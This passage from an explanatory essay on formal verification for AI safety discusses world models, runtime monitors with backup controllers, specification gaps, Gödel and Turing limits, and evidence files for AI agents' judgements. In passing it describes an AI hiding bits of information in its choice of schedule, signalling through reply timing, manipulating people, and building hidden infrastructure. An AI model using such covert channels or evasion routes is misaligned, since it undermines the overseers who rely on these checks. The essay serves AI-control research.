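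His main example is a machine that assembles DNA and comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, a program would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that safety rarely requires a precise prediction. A model can leave many things uncertain as long as the truth lies within the range it allows. The vaccine store's rule, for example, gives only an upper limit, so the verifier never needs the exact temperature. To check a virus, a program could model each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies,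 and Ammann accepts that it is beyond current capabilities.

This question is much narrower than whether a piece of DNA is harmful. Dickson also mentions DNA that somebody inserts into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The test would miss this DNA because it does not have to enter the cell by itself. In another comment, Omohundro proposes avoiding the biology. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing else. This is feasible, but it is again a rule about outputs, and the board would have to judge the effects of the sequences without a proof.

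A cautious model can also be useless. If the vaccine store's rule allowed for a rise of ten degrees an hour, it would almost certainly be true, but the verifier would never let the AI switch the cooling off. Hatfield-Dodds does not believe models of this kind can be both true and informative enough to matter. Ammann expects them to work where the science is solid and small causes do not have large, unpredictable effects, as in managing electrical grids. They cannot settle this by argument, and the answer probably differs between applications.

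#### When the model is wrong

Suppose somebody leaves the door of the vaccine store open and the temperature rises by four degrees in an hour. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false. Ammann therefore proposes a monitor that compares measurements with the model's predictions. If they disagree, a simple backup controller takes over and switches the cooling on.

The backup also makes the proof easier, because the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still keep the store below 8°C after the next step or two, not that the AI's whole plan is safe. This short-term guarantee is enough because the verifier repeats the check as the plan proceeds.

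The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, so a monitor that tests the model is still useful. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitor but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The monitor can still miss changes that it does not measure, as the passport safeguard missed the unrecorded edit, and it may detect an error too late for the backup to recover.

### Defining harm

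Some effects are hard to specify even for someone who could predict them. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must never misinform. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, and the chatbot's developers cannot know where its answers will end up.

Ammann concedes that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and that the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. For other problems, she argues, the specification only has to list states to avoid, such as a temperature above 8°C, rather than define harm in general. A commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work would remain possible under such restrictions, and how anyone would write a safety specification that covers manipulating people.

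Ammann proposes limiting how much an AI can communicate as a partial answer to manipulation. Suppose the AI plans deliveries, and 1,024 schedules meet the specification. Its choice of schedule could carry up to ten bits of hidden information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the AI must also prove that its schedule is the only correct one, it can only give that schedule or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. This works only for questions with a single correct answer, and another commenter points out that an AI could also signal through how long it takes to reply.

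### What a specification leaves out

The specification for the vaccine store sets an upper temperature limit but no lower one, so the verifier would approve a plan that freezes the vaccines, which ruins many of them. The proof would be correct, and translating the sentence into logic more accurately would not help, because the sentence itself omits the lower limit.

Ammann suggests using AI to look for surprising consequences of a specification. A search for the coldest permitted temperature would expose this gap. She adds that most approaches to AI safety face the same problem, and that people can at least read and criticise an explicit specification. Both points are fair, but somebody still has to recognise that a surprising consequence is bad.

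Safety is hardest to prove when the harm would occur in another system. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. Proving that the program itself behaves as intended is realistic, but proving that it damages no other system would require a description of every system it might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. The same argument applies to DNA, where knowledge of the systems involved is far less exact.

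Omohundro responds that the owners of databases, hardware and other infrastructure should prove that attackers of a specified kind cannot break their systems. The commenter's program would then be harmless because the database would have no such bug. This goal is more realistic than proving an AI harmless, and it fits ARIA's move to cybersecurity. Another participant objects that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure, and Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem.

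### The machine and the people around it

A buyer who has checked a proof about a DNA machine must also confirm that the proof describes the actual machine. Dickson notes that the machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and that users of an online chatbot cannot inspect the system at all. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would require intensive, continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

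Ammann proposes cryptographically signing each certificate so that a user can confirm which system it belongs to and that nobody has changed it since. In some cases, cryptography could also let the owner prove a property without revealing the design. However, a signature identifies the device that holds the key, so the user also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

People can also defeat the scheme, for example by unplugging the store or connecting the AI to the cooling without the verifier. Nor can the verifier determine how much risk is acceptable, such as whether the specification should allow a 1% chance that a batch of vaccines spoils. The 2026 thesis therefore includes funding for research on how the people affected could help set such limits, and on what would give a regulator reason to trust another organisation's proof.

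### Incompleteness and undecidability

Critics also argue from mathematics that no system of rules can be enough. Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. In its modern form, it applies to every formal system that has axioms and rules a program can list, can carry out basic arithmetic, and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every such system leaves some statement about numbers neither proved nor refuted.

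Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". The argument that G is true takes three steps:

1. Suppose the system proved G. That proof would have a number.
2. The system could confirm by calculation that this number belongs to a proof of G. It would therefore also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G.
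3. A consistent system cannot prove both, so G has no proof. This is what G states, so G is true.

Adding G as an axiom does not solve the problem, because the larger system has an unprovable statement of its own. By Gödel's second theorem, such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

These theorems are compatible with Gödel's earlier proof that ordinary logic is complete, meaning that everything that follows from a set of axioms can be derived from them. G is true, but it does not follow from the axioms of arithmetic alone.

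Undecidability is a limit on programs. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. This rules out a universal safety test. Suppose that a controller for the vaccine store first runs some program P and, if P finishes, switches the cooling off for good. The controller is dangerous exactly if P finishes, so a test that could correctly judge every such controller would also solve Turing's problem. (The undecidable grammars described earlier have the same kind of limit.)

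In the comment thread about Dickson's article, Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible. For example, the controller could stop P after a minute and keep the cooling on regardless of the result. A verifier can reject any controller that comes without a proof.

#### A paper on the limits of finite systems

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) makes the much wider claim that every consistent and sufficiently expressive system with finitely many rules has at least one theorem that it cannot produce by itself. The claim covers AI systems, formal verifiers and even legal systems, and an appendix applies it to a language model combined with a formal verifier.

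The main argument is that each rule rewrites one expression at a time, so no series of such steps can produce a statement about the rules as a whole. But Gödel's numbering makes such statements possible. Standard arithmetic can state that G has no proof in arithmetic, and it can prove that this is true if arithmetic is consistent, but it cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent.

The paper's example does not fit its own definition either. It has two rules for addition, where s(x) is the number after x:

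- 0 + x → x
- s(x) + y → s(x + y)

Buono adds two foreign symbols, a and b, and correctly notes that neither rule applies to a + b. But the definition requires an expression that the system can derive from its starting terms, which are numbers such as 0 and s(0). Neither a nor b appears in those terms or in the rules, so the system can never derive a + b.

Buono also wrongly states that a program can decide whether a statement is derivable by listing all derivations. The list is endless, so a statement that has not appeared yet may still appear later. For consistent systems with enough arithmetic, no program can decide derivability for all statements.

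Buono also mentions a purely formal proof along Gödel's lines. Such a proof works, but the result is Gödel's theorem, which holds only under certain conditions. The shop's returns policy does not meet them, because it contains no arithmetic and has a finite closure, so a program can answer every question about what it implies.

#### What follows for a model and a verifier

Suppose a language model writes proofs and a sound verifier accepts only those that are valid in one fixed formal system. If the system meets the conditions of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, the verifier will never accept a proof of the system's Gödel sentence, G, however good the model is. Some true statements about safety may also have no proof in the system, and the verifier would then refuse a safe action.

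A verifier that requires a proof can be sound even if it is incomplete, because incompleteness means that some proofs are missing, not that existing proofs are wrong. Incompleteness therefore does not imply that any accepted action is unsafe. Gödel's second theorem does mean that the proof system cannot establish its own consistency, so trust in it has to come from elsewhere, such as a stronger system or long experience. Ordinary bugs in the verifier, like the one in Lean's core, are a more practical concern.

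Most missing proofs have more ordinary causes. Amazon's solver can run out of time on complicated arithmetic, or a claim can stay unsettled because nobody has recorded a fact it depends on. More computing time or an added fact can fix these cases, but neither helps with G.

### Cyc and the cost of common knowledge

A world model needs facts and rules before anyone can prove anything from it. The best-known attempt to write down everyday knowledge for computers, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once, is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Specialists wrote most of it by hand in a formal language. By 2017, Cyc contained about 24.5 million statements and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work, but it had not given computers general common sense.

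Exceptions are one reason the work is so slow. Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, calls formalising all the relevant parts of the world a "nearly infeasible challenge". The rule that birds fly needs an exception for penguins, and he points out that even a penguin can fly with a jet pack. A large collection of rules also slows the search for a proof.

Language models have made it much cheaper to write statements down. For about $7,000, Hu and colleagues extracted more triples from GPT-5.1 than Cyc had statements after three decades. At the error rate in their sample, however, about 770,000 of the triples would be false. Comparing the totals also overstates the language model's achievement, because triples are simple facts, while Cyc includes general rules. A wrong rule can produce a wrong conclusion in every case it covers.

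Models can also write rules, as Amazon's service does from company documents, but checking them still takes a lot of work. If a model suggests that a vaccine store warms by at most two degrees an hour, somebody has to measure the warming on a hot day, with the store nearly empty and the door seal worn. The SAILS team had to do similar work in its 80 interviews, because much of what people know about a supply chain is not in any text that a model could have learned from.

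Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would give major support to formal safety proofs only once it was superintelligent, if at all. He already saw good evidence that AI would help with the proofs themselves, and language models now write proofs of new mathematics in Lean. His doubts were mainly about modelling and specification, which remain the difficult parts. Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

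### Checking the inputs to a judgement

Some judgements will stay informal, but a program can still check what they were based on. Niko Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, describes a practice for software that AI agents write. One of his examples is the requirement that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form. No formula defines "prominently", so an agent has to judge it. The practice works as follows:

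1. The agent judges whether the software meets the requirement.
2. It writes an evidence file that lists the inputs it used, such as parts of the code, and explains its reasoning.
3. Whenever somebody changes the software, an automatic test checks that the file exists and that the listed inputs are still accurate.
4. If an input has changed, the test fails and the agent has to judge again.

Matsakis has built a small tool for this, Habeas Codicem, which also requires certain inputs. For example, the evidence file must include any function that a developer has marked as part of a requirement.

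Like the passport safeguard, the test treats an earlier judgement as stale when an input changes. It cannot check the reasoning, which is in ordinary language, so Matsakis has other agents re-examine old explanations even when no input has changed. He expects them to find mistakes over time, partly because models improve and partly because an agent may notice something different on a second attempt. He also considers the practice useful where a formal proof is possible but would take more effort than preventing the mistake is worth.

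Recording inputs helps only if the relevant ones are recorded. Suppose the agent lists the code that displays the warning but not the separate file that sets its colour. If a designer later changes the text to pale grey on white, the test still passes. The same could happen in the vaccine store if the record behind an engineer's judgement of how fast it warms up listed the cooling unit and the insulation but not the door seal.
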